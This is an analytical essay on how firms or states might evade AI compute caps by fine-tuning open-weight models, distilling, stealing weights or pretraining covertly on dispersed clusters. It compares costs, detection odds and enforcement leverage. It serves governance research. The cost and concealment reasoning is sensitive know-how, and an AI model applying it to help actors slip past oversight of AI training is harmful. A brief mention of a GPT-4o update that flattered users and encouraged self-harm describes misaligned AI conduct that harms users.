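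A sufficiently capable model could make up for some of this. Barnett worries that a model able to automate AI research could bring rapid progress in methods through inference alone, which would give a thief research labor as well as the product. Anthropic's threshold for that ability is high. Either the model would have to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress would have to accelerate dramatically in a way that probably came from automated research. In August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to rud.is, it did so with noticeably less conviction than before because its best tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

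## How far fine-tuning released models can go

An evader can also start from a model whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Some of these models are very capable. In early December 2026 the strongest was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights and comes with its own licence. It is available from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

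Fine-tuning a released model is the cheapest route because somebody else has already paid for pretraining. Rahman's evader would need $6.3 million of hardware to match DeepSeek-V3 but can download it for almost nothing, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is far stronger. The download is usually lawful, so the evader has nothing to hide until it breaks a rule on further training or uses the model for something illegal. It still has to pay for chips to run the model and for any training it adds.

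A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two cases at OpenAI. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would have stayed in use even if OpenAI had stopped offering the model.

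### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it took the strongest open model on each day and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. An open model can therefore count as having caught up while its estimated score is still slightly lower. If its score must be higher than the closed model's, the estimated lag grows to six months. An earlier study with the same index found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

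Epoch AI expects its figures to understate the gap, partly because the leading closed companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Another reason is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

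The most recent estimate is from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the date because models improve in jumps. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

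Government testers have found longer lags. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar result for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

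| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day since January | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, tests of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
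| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | About 6 months |

These estimates use different tests and different definitions of catching up, so the table can't show whether the gap is closing. The estimated lag is three to eight months, or perhaps ten on private tests. A copier who downloads a model therefore gets roughly what the leading companies were selling less than a year earlier.

Hidden pretraining looks weak compared with fine-tuning a released model. Covenant-72B, which volunteers pretrained over the internet, scored close to Llama-2-70B on a general knowledge exam, about 32 months after Meta released Llama-2-70B in July 2023. Llama-2-70B has 113 points on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, has 148. That 35-point difference is more than four times the average gap of eight points between open and closed models. A rich evader would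 do better than the volunteers did, but would still have to close a large gap to match a model it could download for free.

### What further training adds

Fine-tuning can improve a released model as well as adapt it. The clearest measured case is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek built by adding reinforcement learning to its earlier model V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and R1 about 4 × 10^24 in total, so the extra training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or a fifth of the original run. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142. That nine-point gain is about the size of the gap between the best open and best closed models. The figure for extra training is rough because both compute totals are estimates and DeepSeek kept improving R1 after its first release.

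Reinforcement learning helped much more with mathematics than with questions that also require knowledge. DeepSeek reported that its ordinary chat version of V3 solved about 39 per cent of the AIME mathematics problems, and R1 about 80 per cent. On GPQA's science questions, the score rose from 59 to about 72 per cent.

Moonshot's latest models are a similar example at a larger scale. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that the two models share a pretrained base. Between K3's release in July and K3.1 Pro's in October, the share of false claims in Moonshot's stress test fell from 23.4 to 8.3 per cent, and the score on its long coding tasks rose from about 56 to 61 per cent.

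K3.1 Pro also solved 65.7 per cent of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. On another broad index, it scored 55 at launch, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). K3 was 95 days behind the closed companies when Moonshot published its weights, by Raschka's measure. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so Moonshot gained on them without pretraining a new model. Moonshot hasn't said how much compute this took. It also has an expert team and a supply of overseas chips, which most evaders would lack.

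Companies with much less at stake in secrecy also fine-tune released models, as Cursor did for Composer 2. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia, reports that the share of new fine-tuned open models that start from Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Released models can also generate training data for other models. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, pretrained its Inkling model itself but used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate data for the first stage of fine-tuning. Moonshot's terms allow this, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not.

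Commercial developers have strong reasons to keep costs down, so their choices are decent evidence that adapting a released model is a better way to make a useful product than pretraining a new one. Their choices are weaker evidence about behaviour under a cap, as are those of the Chinese companies.

### Post-training on scattered machines

An evader could download a base model and train it further on dispersed machines, an option that falls between copying a model and covertly pretraining one. Reinforcement learning suits this because separate machines can generate the model's attempts at tasks. A small group of chips then uses the scored attempts to update the weights, which the other machines download periodically.

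In reinforcement learning, scattered machines have to send back very little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes, while a full set of proposed changes to a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. In pretraining, every site must keep sending these much larger sets of changes, even if compression shrinks them. The only large transfer in reinforcement learning is sending new weights to the machines, which can keep working with slightly old ones while they wait.

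A modest organisation could also afford the compute. At full speed, six clusters of 16 H100s could do the 7 × 10^23 FLOP of DeepSeek's extra training in about three months. At the price in the treaty proposal, the chips would cost around $3 million. A real project would probably need several times more chips, because reinforcement learning seldom keeps them near their top speed. Meta used about the same amount of compute, 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, to pretrain Llama-2-70B from scratch. An evader with that much compute would gain far more by improving DeepSeek-V3 than by repeating Meta's run, even with today's better methods.

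There are few public examples of dispersed post-training, however. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 may have been worse than the model it started from. For INTELLECT-3, in late 2025, the company applied reinforcement learning to Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, using 512 Nvidia H200 chips in a single cluster, and got a stronger model than Zhipu's own version. Prime Intellect had built tools for training on scattered machines but evidently still preferred one site when it could have one. The improvement is therefore good evidence for fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the work can be spread across many sites.

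Model size may be a harder limit than connection speed, because a site that generates attempts has to hold the whole model in memory. DeepSeek-V3 fits comfortably on 16 H100s at one byte per weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 2.8 terabytes at that precision and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per weight, so Barnett's figure of one terabyte for the top open models is out of date for the largest of them. The draft treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters would therefore make the best open model awkward to run or train at a single small site, but it would do little to stop work on models of DeepSeek-V3's size. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

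### What worst-case tests have found

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker with plenty of compute fine-tuned it. Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing available. For hacking, they trained the model on security contests, in which players break into systems set up for the purpose.

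The fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models of the time, it might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not advance the frontier of open models much. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

The study is reassuring about gpt-oss but much less so about later releases, because it compared gpt-oss with o3 and the other open models of mid-2025, all of which newer open models have overtaken. Comparing a new model with those already in circulation also has a weakness as a safety test. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a developer could pass every time while open models as a group became steadily more dangerous.

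Moonshot applies a version of the same test. It says it aims not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Closed models can advance that frontier, so the limit allows an open model with any level of cyber capability if closed models reached that level a few months earlier.

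Governments tested the 2026 models as released, without fine-tuning them to be more dangerous. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well short of the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Another test measured how well models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved in about 20 of the 41 tasks and K3 in none.

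K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this, so an attacker would have had little need to fine-tune it to make it comply. The remaining question was how much more capable fine-tuning could make it.

Moonshot answered part of that question three months later. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent. A version Moonshot trained without holding back security-related data solved 90.5 per cent. According to Maier, hacking ability rose mostly as a by-product of post-training on general data, which contained some security material and tasks. Removing that material lowered the score by only 9.5 points.

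A test at release can badly understate what later post-training will get out of the same base model. Government testers measured K3 but could not measure what Moonshot was about to make from it. Withholding the relevant data from post-training is also a weak barrier when general coding practice teaches much of the same skill. How far an outsider could go is less clear, because most attackers could not afford Moonshot's reinforcement learning. But they may not need it, since by Moonshot's count DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Epoch AI also found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

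Running these models is also cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI's testers roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 at advertised prices, and would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Biology could turn out differently because it depends more on knowledge that a model learns in pretraining. Casper and colleagues report that several teams have reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering the pretraining text, and that the resulting models are harder to retrain for harm. Filtering did not work when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. The evidence so far suggests that filtering helps much more when developers leave out whole scientific fields than when they leave out a narrow topic.

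### Rules on modified models

European law applies to fine-tuners only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to calculate that threshold.

| Released model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Further training that would make a modifier a provider (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
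| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP of extra training to turn DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, into R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025. An outside company could have done the same without becoming a provider under European law, because this is below the compute threshold for modifying DeepSeek-V3. The fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is nearly five times what DeepSeek used.

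A proportional test also gives the most freedom to people who start from the largest models, which are usually the most capable and worry regulators most. It is a sensible way to decide who should write a model's documentation, since a small company that adjusts somebody else's model has not really built a new one. But it is a weak check on dangerous abilities, because a modest amount of well-chosen training can change what a model can do.

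The draft treaty's cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is far stricter. It is a seventh of the compute DeepSeek used for R1, and 2 to 3 per cent of the compute used for the models in the table. It would forbid anything like R1 or K3.1 Pro but allow the small fine-tuning jobs that most businesses do. The cap would be hard to enforce because generating attempts is ordinary inference, so an inspector would have trouble telling a forbidden training project from a busy customer service system. The treaty would rely mainly on its limit on unmonitored clusters, which an evader could get around with a handful of sites, whereas a hidden run at California's threshold would take thousands.

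### What the base model can't supply

A fine-tuner inherits the base model's knowledge as well as its ability. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that models gain most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and DeepSeek's uneven gains fit that pattern. An evader who needs knowledge the base model lacks can let the model search for it or train it on specialist text, but with enough text, this becomes pretraining again.

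Fine-tuners also depend on companies that may stop releasing open models. Epoch AI noted in April that developers often change their minds. Meta's chief executive argued for open release in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed models. Alibaba has shown signs of the same shift, while Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek published R1. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. If the Chinese releases stopped, the best open models would come from American developers such as Amazon and would be about three months further behind on Raschka's measure.

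Sequoia says products built on existing Chinese models would keep working but fall behind newer ones. An evader's copy of a released model, like stolen weights, would also keep working but fall behind, unless a treaty halts the closed companies too. Post-training could offset some of the loss, since Moonshot needed only three months to produce K3.1 Pro from a base model it had already released. Nobody knows how many more such improvements a fixed base allows.

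## When copying is not enough

An evader who relies on copying can never have a better model than the best one it can steal, distill or download. Other developers have to train that model first, and they decide when a better one will appear.

The dependence can run through several companies. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro relies on Moonshot, which has relied on American models if Anthropic's accusations are right. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking Moonshot's access and that it has started distilling Google's and Meta's models. The blocks did not end the distillation, but Moonshot had to look for other models to distill.

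Few companies supply the open models either. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten main open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine came from Chinese companies, and the tenth was OpenAI's gpt-oss. A change of policy in Beijing could therefore cut off most of the supply.

How much capability a copier misses depends on the task. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems and 24 hours, with no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a larger system that runs Astra, solved nine. A system that ran Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 solved none and cost about $2,000, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Reviewers judged the Kimi system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which implies a lag of at least ten months. Ten problems are a small sample,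 and Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Still, an actor who needed this ability and assumed an average lag of a few months would badly underestimate the gap.

Distillation is also limited by the student's existing abilities. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes experiments in which small models wrote their own attempts at problems and learned from a teacher model's corrections. The training made the students more reliable on a single try. But no student did as well on one try after training as it had with many tries before, and the range of problems it could solve at all hardly grew. The gain came from problems that the student could already solve some of the time. Larger students may behave differently.

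Four situations might lead an evader to pretrain a model in secret to get past these limits. It may want to surpass the frontier models. A cap may have ended new releases and cut off access to teacher models. It may distrust models made abroad, or it may need a kind of model that nobody offers. In all four cases, the evader would have to meet the demands of pretraining, which are best measured from a run that nobody tried to hide.

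### What an ordinary pretraining run takes

Marin is an open research project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit. Its staff publish their code, data and experiments as they work. Its latest model, Marin 535B, has 535 billion weights, about 23 billion of which are active for any one token. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese report on the project, puts the planned training at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 2.7 times the draft treaty's cap, about a quarter of Europe's main threshold and less than a thirtieth of California's.

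The Marin team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from 15 July and a deadline in December. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, says the schedule allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Pretraining finished on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens, ahead of the 1 December forecast in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the compute. The chips have the capacity of about 1,750 H100s, which would cost roughly $90 million at the prices Rahman uses for H100 systems. This is a guess at the cost of the GB200s, which have their own prices.

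The run also gives a useful check on how fast chips work in practice. Each GB200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, by Rahman's figures. Eighty days contain about 6.9 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would have completed

768 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 6.9 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Marin needed 2.7 × 10^24, so its chips ran at a little over a fifth of their theoretical speed. For his seven-site run, which matches DeepSeek-V3, Rahman assumes about 80 per cent of the 16-bit maximum, because he expects the evader to use a faster and less precise 8-bit format. At Marin's efficiency the same run would need about 25 sites and $23 million instead of seven sites and $6.3 million, before counting the extra losses from using more sites. An evader with more time might do better, because Marin's design makes chips spend a lot of time exchanging data, and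 Dial's team asked itself every week whether to keep tuning for speed or launch.

Text was easier to get than Rahman's warning about data might suggest. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin's data pipeline began with 152 open datasets holding 25.25 trillion tokens. The team removed 2.13 trillion duplicate tokens and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to choose the mixture. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, Rahman's run at 10^24 FLOP would use about 3 trillion tokens, which these datasets cover several times over. His run at 10^26 FLOP would use more than 90 trillion, far more than they hold.

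Ten people work full-time on Marin. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that an earlier 32-billion-weight run had only one, who could not keep up with training faults. That run used borrowed chips that their owner could reclaim at any time. Hall credits preparation for the new run going "almost boringly well". The team had already trained two models of similar design at about 10^23 FLOP each, and had used a series of smaller models to predict how the big one would behave. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Marin's experience suggests that ten good engineers may be enough at this scale, but a secret team could not discuss faults in public or leave the data centre to a cloud company, as Marin's staff could.

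Marin 535B still needs post-training, so its final quality is unknown. The project's smaller Snowball model offers a rough guide. The team tried more than 100 post-trained versions of it, and in *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) puts the released one nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Feuer also reports that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other young laboratories buy theirs from brokers. A covert developer would face the same shortage and would have a reason to avoid brokers.

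### Passing the frontier

An actor that wants a model better than every existing one can't rely on copying alone. It needs new training, though it may start that training from a copy.

Spreading a run over small sites is a poor option for this actor. Rahman estimates that a hidden run with GPT-5's compute would cost $2.32 billion. His $3.8 billion run costs 64 per cent more but yields only about a tenth more compute after the quality adjustment, which still leaves it nearly 50 times short of the leading models.

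Without a cap, a company that could afford to pass the frontier would do better to train in an ordinary data centre and report the run. Secrecy becomes attractive when governments forbid the run, and by then it makes more sense for a state to hide one large site than thousands of small ones. Barnett points out that states may stockpile chips before a ban and may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. At Marin's efficiency, a site with 100,000 H100s, the largest that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, would complete 10^27 FLOP in about 17 months but would be hard to conceal. A site with 10,000 would take about 14 years.

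A state that wanted to pass a frozen frontier would therefore have a reason to pretrain covertly, but much less reason to spread the run across many tiny clusters. An inspector who searched only for networks of such clusters would probably miss this state's run.

### When a cap has ended new releases

Barnett's paper of August 2026 is the strongest argument that copying will matter less, and new training more, once governments impose a cap. He asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later decide to do so, and he builds on the draft treaty. States would impose the training cap, move chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the cap less effective, such as work on training methods and distributed training.

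Under this plan, people could keep using existing models because, according to Barnett, those models are not "catastrophically dangerous". He defines the term broadly to cover any model that can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build one that can, as well as any model that somebody could modify into either. Letting people keep existing models makes the halt less burdensome, and Barnett expects public support for it to depend partly on that burden.

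Barnett argues that governments can hope to prevent training but could hardly police how models are used. Deleting a catastrophically dangerous model after it has been trained would not be enough, because ordinary training leaves copies and saved versions on many chips. Publishing or leaking the weights would make control harder still. So the danger that remains under a cap comes from new training and new releases.

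A cap therefore limits what an actor can get by copying. Stolen weights, published weights and the answers of any model still on sale would all come from systems that governments had decided to tolerate. An actor who wants a system they would not tolerate must train it, or take it from somebody who has. Barnett names distributed training as one of the main ways to train such a system on small unmonitored clusters.

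The argument depends on governments judging existing models correctly and imposing the cap in time. Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and that existing tests often miss important abilities. OpenAI already rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical". If governments waited another year or two, they might let people keep models that Barnett would want to forbid, and a thief who had one would not need to train anything.

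### Which losses governments could undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments their control and rates how far they could reverse each one.

| Could governments reverse it? | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in training methods; new paradigms or heavier inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can operate without people |
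| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

By these ratings, the release or theft of a dangerous model is worse than the spread of distributed training. Governments could respond to distributed training by tightening limits on small clusters, though this would cost some money and be somewhat intrusive. They have no comparable response once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

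But Barnett also identifies which developments can cause others, and he includes distributed training among those that could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. A successful hidden run could thus turn a loss that is difficult to reverse into one that is almost impossible to reverse. The ratings are his own judgements, and not all are firm. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse but writes elsewhere that a wide enough spread of hardware might be effectively irreversible.

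### Whether an old model can still improve

One can reply to Barnett using his own definition, which counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it into a dangerous one. By that definition, existing models are safe to leave in circulation only if no later post-training could make them dangerous. The jump in hacking ability from Moonshot's K3 to K3.1 Pro, which share a pretrained base, is a reason to doubt that this condition holds.

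Smaller developers have improved open models too. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the open model GLM-5.3 Flash and raised its scores on six tests of professional work by an average of 4.1 points. On the company's internal tests, the resulting model beat Claude Fable 5 and came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5, at $0.13 a task against about $7 for Opus. A company's tests in its own speciality tend to favour its model, and the gain is weak evidence of general ability. But an actor who wants one skill would care mainly about such results.

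Such progress does not always require a better model to imitate, either. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) collected solutions to Python tasks from leading commercial models and kept only those that passed hidden tests. Fine-tuning on these solutions did not help student models that were already competent programmers, and sometimes made them worse. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did improve them. The students were not fully independent, because the commercial models had helped to build the curriculum, but a program that checks answers would keep working after a cap had cut off access to every teacher model.

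Secret post-training therefore competes with covert pretraining even under a cap. DeepSeek's extra training for R1 used about a quarter as much compute as Marin, and it started from a far better model than a first attempt at pretraining would probably produce. Either job would break the draft treaty.

### Distrust and unusual needs

A government might refuse to build on another country's model because it cannot tell what went into the model. Lambert's lecture distinguishes open-weight developers, who publish only the finished weights, from open-source developers such as Marin and the Allen Institute's OLMo project, who also publish the training data and code. Someone who distrusts Chinese weights can use an open-source model instead and inspect how its developers made it, though these models perform worse.

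Distrust can be a reason to pay for a new model, but not to hide the work. Open Athena presents Marin as an alternative to AI that companies build "inside a black box" and streams its training progress publicly. European governments could also train a shared model openly. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* says distributed training would let them combine clusters that are individually too small and would make it easier to find electricity. A distrustful government would have reason to train in secret only under a cap, which would make a run the size of Marin's illegal. Even then, it could start from a fully open model published before the cap.

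An actor could also want a model that no developer sells, such as one trained on an unusual kind of data. Kryś and colleagues mention private conversations, car telemetry and security-camera recordings as data that owners hesitate to hand over, and a state could add its own secret files. However, specialised models tend to be small. Open Athena's one-billion-weight DNA model rivals the much larger Evo 2 40B after about 1,980 times less training compute. Even if Evo 2 40B had used 10^25 FLOP, the smaller model would have needed only about 5 × 10^21. The draft treaty would not require permission for a training run of that size, and the revoked American order of 2023 required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences only above 10^23 FLOP, so the developer would not have to evade either rule.

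The remaining case is a model that is both unusual and very large, such as a general model trained mostly on a state's classified data. Fine-tuning an existing model on that data would be the obvious first step. Few actors seem likely to need more than that, though this is another guess.

### Four actors compared

For four kinds of actor, the table compares the most promising copying route with dispersed covert pretraining. The pretraining figures are Rahman's, and the entries marked as guesses have no direct source.

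| Actor and route | Outlay | Time | Capability ceiling | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm avoiding a reporting rule:** improve an open model | $3 million to $13 million of chips (guess) | About 3 months (guess) | 3 to 10 months behind the frontier | Each new open release |
| Same firm: hidden pretraining | $31 million | 2 years | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Chip sellers and silent staff |
| **State short of chips:** distil a closed model into an open one | Up to $3.5 million for 100 billion tokens, plus chips | 6 to 12 months (guess) | 3 to 10 months behind the frontier | Teachers, open releases and some chips |
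| Same state: hidden pretraining | $31 million | 2 years | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Chips it is short of |
| **Small group wanting one dangerous skill:** use an open model | Up to $500,000 | Weeks (guess) | 4 to 7 months behind in hacking | Nobody, after the download |
| Same group: hidden pretraining | $1.6 million | 2 years | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Chip sellers and silent staff |
| **State under a global cap:** steal or download, then post-train | Far below $3.8 billion (guess) | Months (guess) | The best model at the halt, plus later gains | One past theft or release |
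| Same state: hidden pretraining | $3.8 billion | 2 years for the run; 9 or 10 to match a 10^27 model | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at first | Chips from before the halt and thousands of silent staff |

The firm has the least reason to pretrain in secret. It could improve DeepSeek-V3 as much as DeepSeek did and stay below the European threshold for modifiers, so it would not take on the duties that secrecy might help it avoid. The range for its chips assumes they run at anywhere from full speed to Marin's efficiency. Two years is also far too long to wait for a commercial product.

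Dispersing training makes a state's chip shortage worse. Rahman's dispersed run at 10^25 FLOP performs about 2.7 times as many operations as a single cluster would for the same result. RAND estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. At Marin's efficiency, Europe would need all of its chips for about 14 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. A state in that position would do better to rent chips, buy another model's answers or start from published weights. It would still depend on others, as Moonshot's scramble for new teacher models suggests, which gives it a long-term motive to train its own models. Nobody forbids this, so it can train them openly.

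Pretraining makes the least sense for the small group. Its $1.6 million buys less than half of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, two years later, when better models are free to download. Pretraining could make sense only if every available model lacked the skill, for example because all developers had filtered dangerous biology out of their training text. But one developer's unfiltered model would be enough for the group, and older models would still be in circulation. A group this small is also unlikely to have Marin's ten engineers or its years of practice runs, so even the 10^24 figure is optimistic for it.

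Only the state under a cap has a serious case for covert pretraining, and even it would do better to copy at first. A model stolen or downloaded just before the halt would embody up to 10^27 FLOP of training, while the hidden run would be worth about a fiftieth of that. The state would probably then post-train the copied model in secret, though this is again a guess. Pretraining becomes attractive if post-training stops improving the model, if the state failed to get a good model before the halt, or if its leaders insist on a base model that no rival has made. The hidden military data centre would then be a strong alternative to the scattered network.

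Penalties could change these choices, and the expected penalty grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each site has one person who could report it, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so during the run. Both numbers are guesses. If these people act independently, the chance that nobody reports a network of n sites is 0.999^n, which is 99.8 per cent for the two sites of the cheapest run, about 97 per cent for the 34 sites at 10^25 FLOP, and under 1 per cent for the 4,706 sites at 10^26. Rahman's proposed memory limit would add more sites and lower that chance further. MIRI also counts on an inventory of AI chips at the start of a halt, which would leave an evader few chips to hide.

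An actor can weigh all this in a single sum. If C is the outlay for a route, p the chance of discovery and L the loss that discovery would bring, the route's expected cost is

C + p × L.

The actor first discards every route that cannot deliver the capability it needs, then takes the one with the lowest expected cost. The cheapest hidden run has such a low cost, C, that it could be the better choice if copying carried even a modestly higher expected penalty, p × L. A state might fear retaliation for a theft more than the discovery of two small sites on its own soil. But a lawful download carries no penalty, so it beats the hidden run unless governments outlaw possession of the model or the model is not good enough. For the largest hidden runs, C is in the billions and the chance of detection, p, is close to one, so copying would have to be extremely dangerous for pretraining to be the better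 choice.

An actor will therefore choose covert pretraining only if every cheaper route either provides less capability than the actor needs or carries a greater expected penalty.

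## How much governance effort dispersed training deserves

A government deciding where to direct its enforcement effort can make the same comparison. If an actor takes the adequate route with the lowest expected cost, a new measure affects that actor only if it closes that route or raises its expected cost, so adding obstacles to other routes achieves nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose an evader can get a good enough model in any of four ways. The table gives the evader's expected cost for each, in millions of dollars, including likely penalties. The numbers are fictional.

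| What the government does | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Theft | Hidden pretraining | What the evader pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Doubles the cost of hidden pretraining | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| Adds 10 to fine-tuning | 12 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Adds 10 to fine-tuning and 10 to distillation | 12 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

Doubling the cost of hidden pretraining has no effect, because the evader still downloads a model and fine-tunes it for $2 million. Adding $10 million to the cost of fine-tuning raises the evader's cost by only $3 million, because it switches to distillation. The evader pays the full $10 million more only if the government acts on both fine-tuning and distillation.

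If E_1 is the cost of the cheapest adequate route, E_2 is the cost of the next cheapest, and a measure adds Δ to the first, the evader's cost rises by

min(Δ, E_2 − E_1).

Adding Δ to any other route alone raises the evader's cost by nothing.

Dispersed training deserves a different level of governance effort when a downloaded or distilled model is not good enough for the evader. The next table covers those cases.

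| Situation | What the government does | Theft | Hidden pretraining | What the evader pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen model is good enough | Nothing | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Same | Doubles the cost of hidden pretraining | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Same | Adds 30 to theft | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Same | Does both | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| No existing model is good enough | Nothing | Inadequate | 40 | 40 |
| Same | Doubles the cost of hidden pretraining | Inadequate | 80 | 80 |

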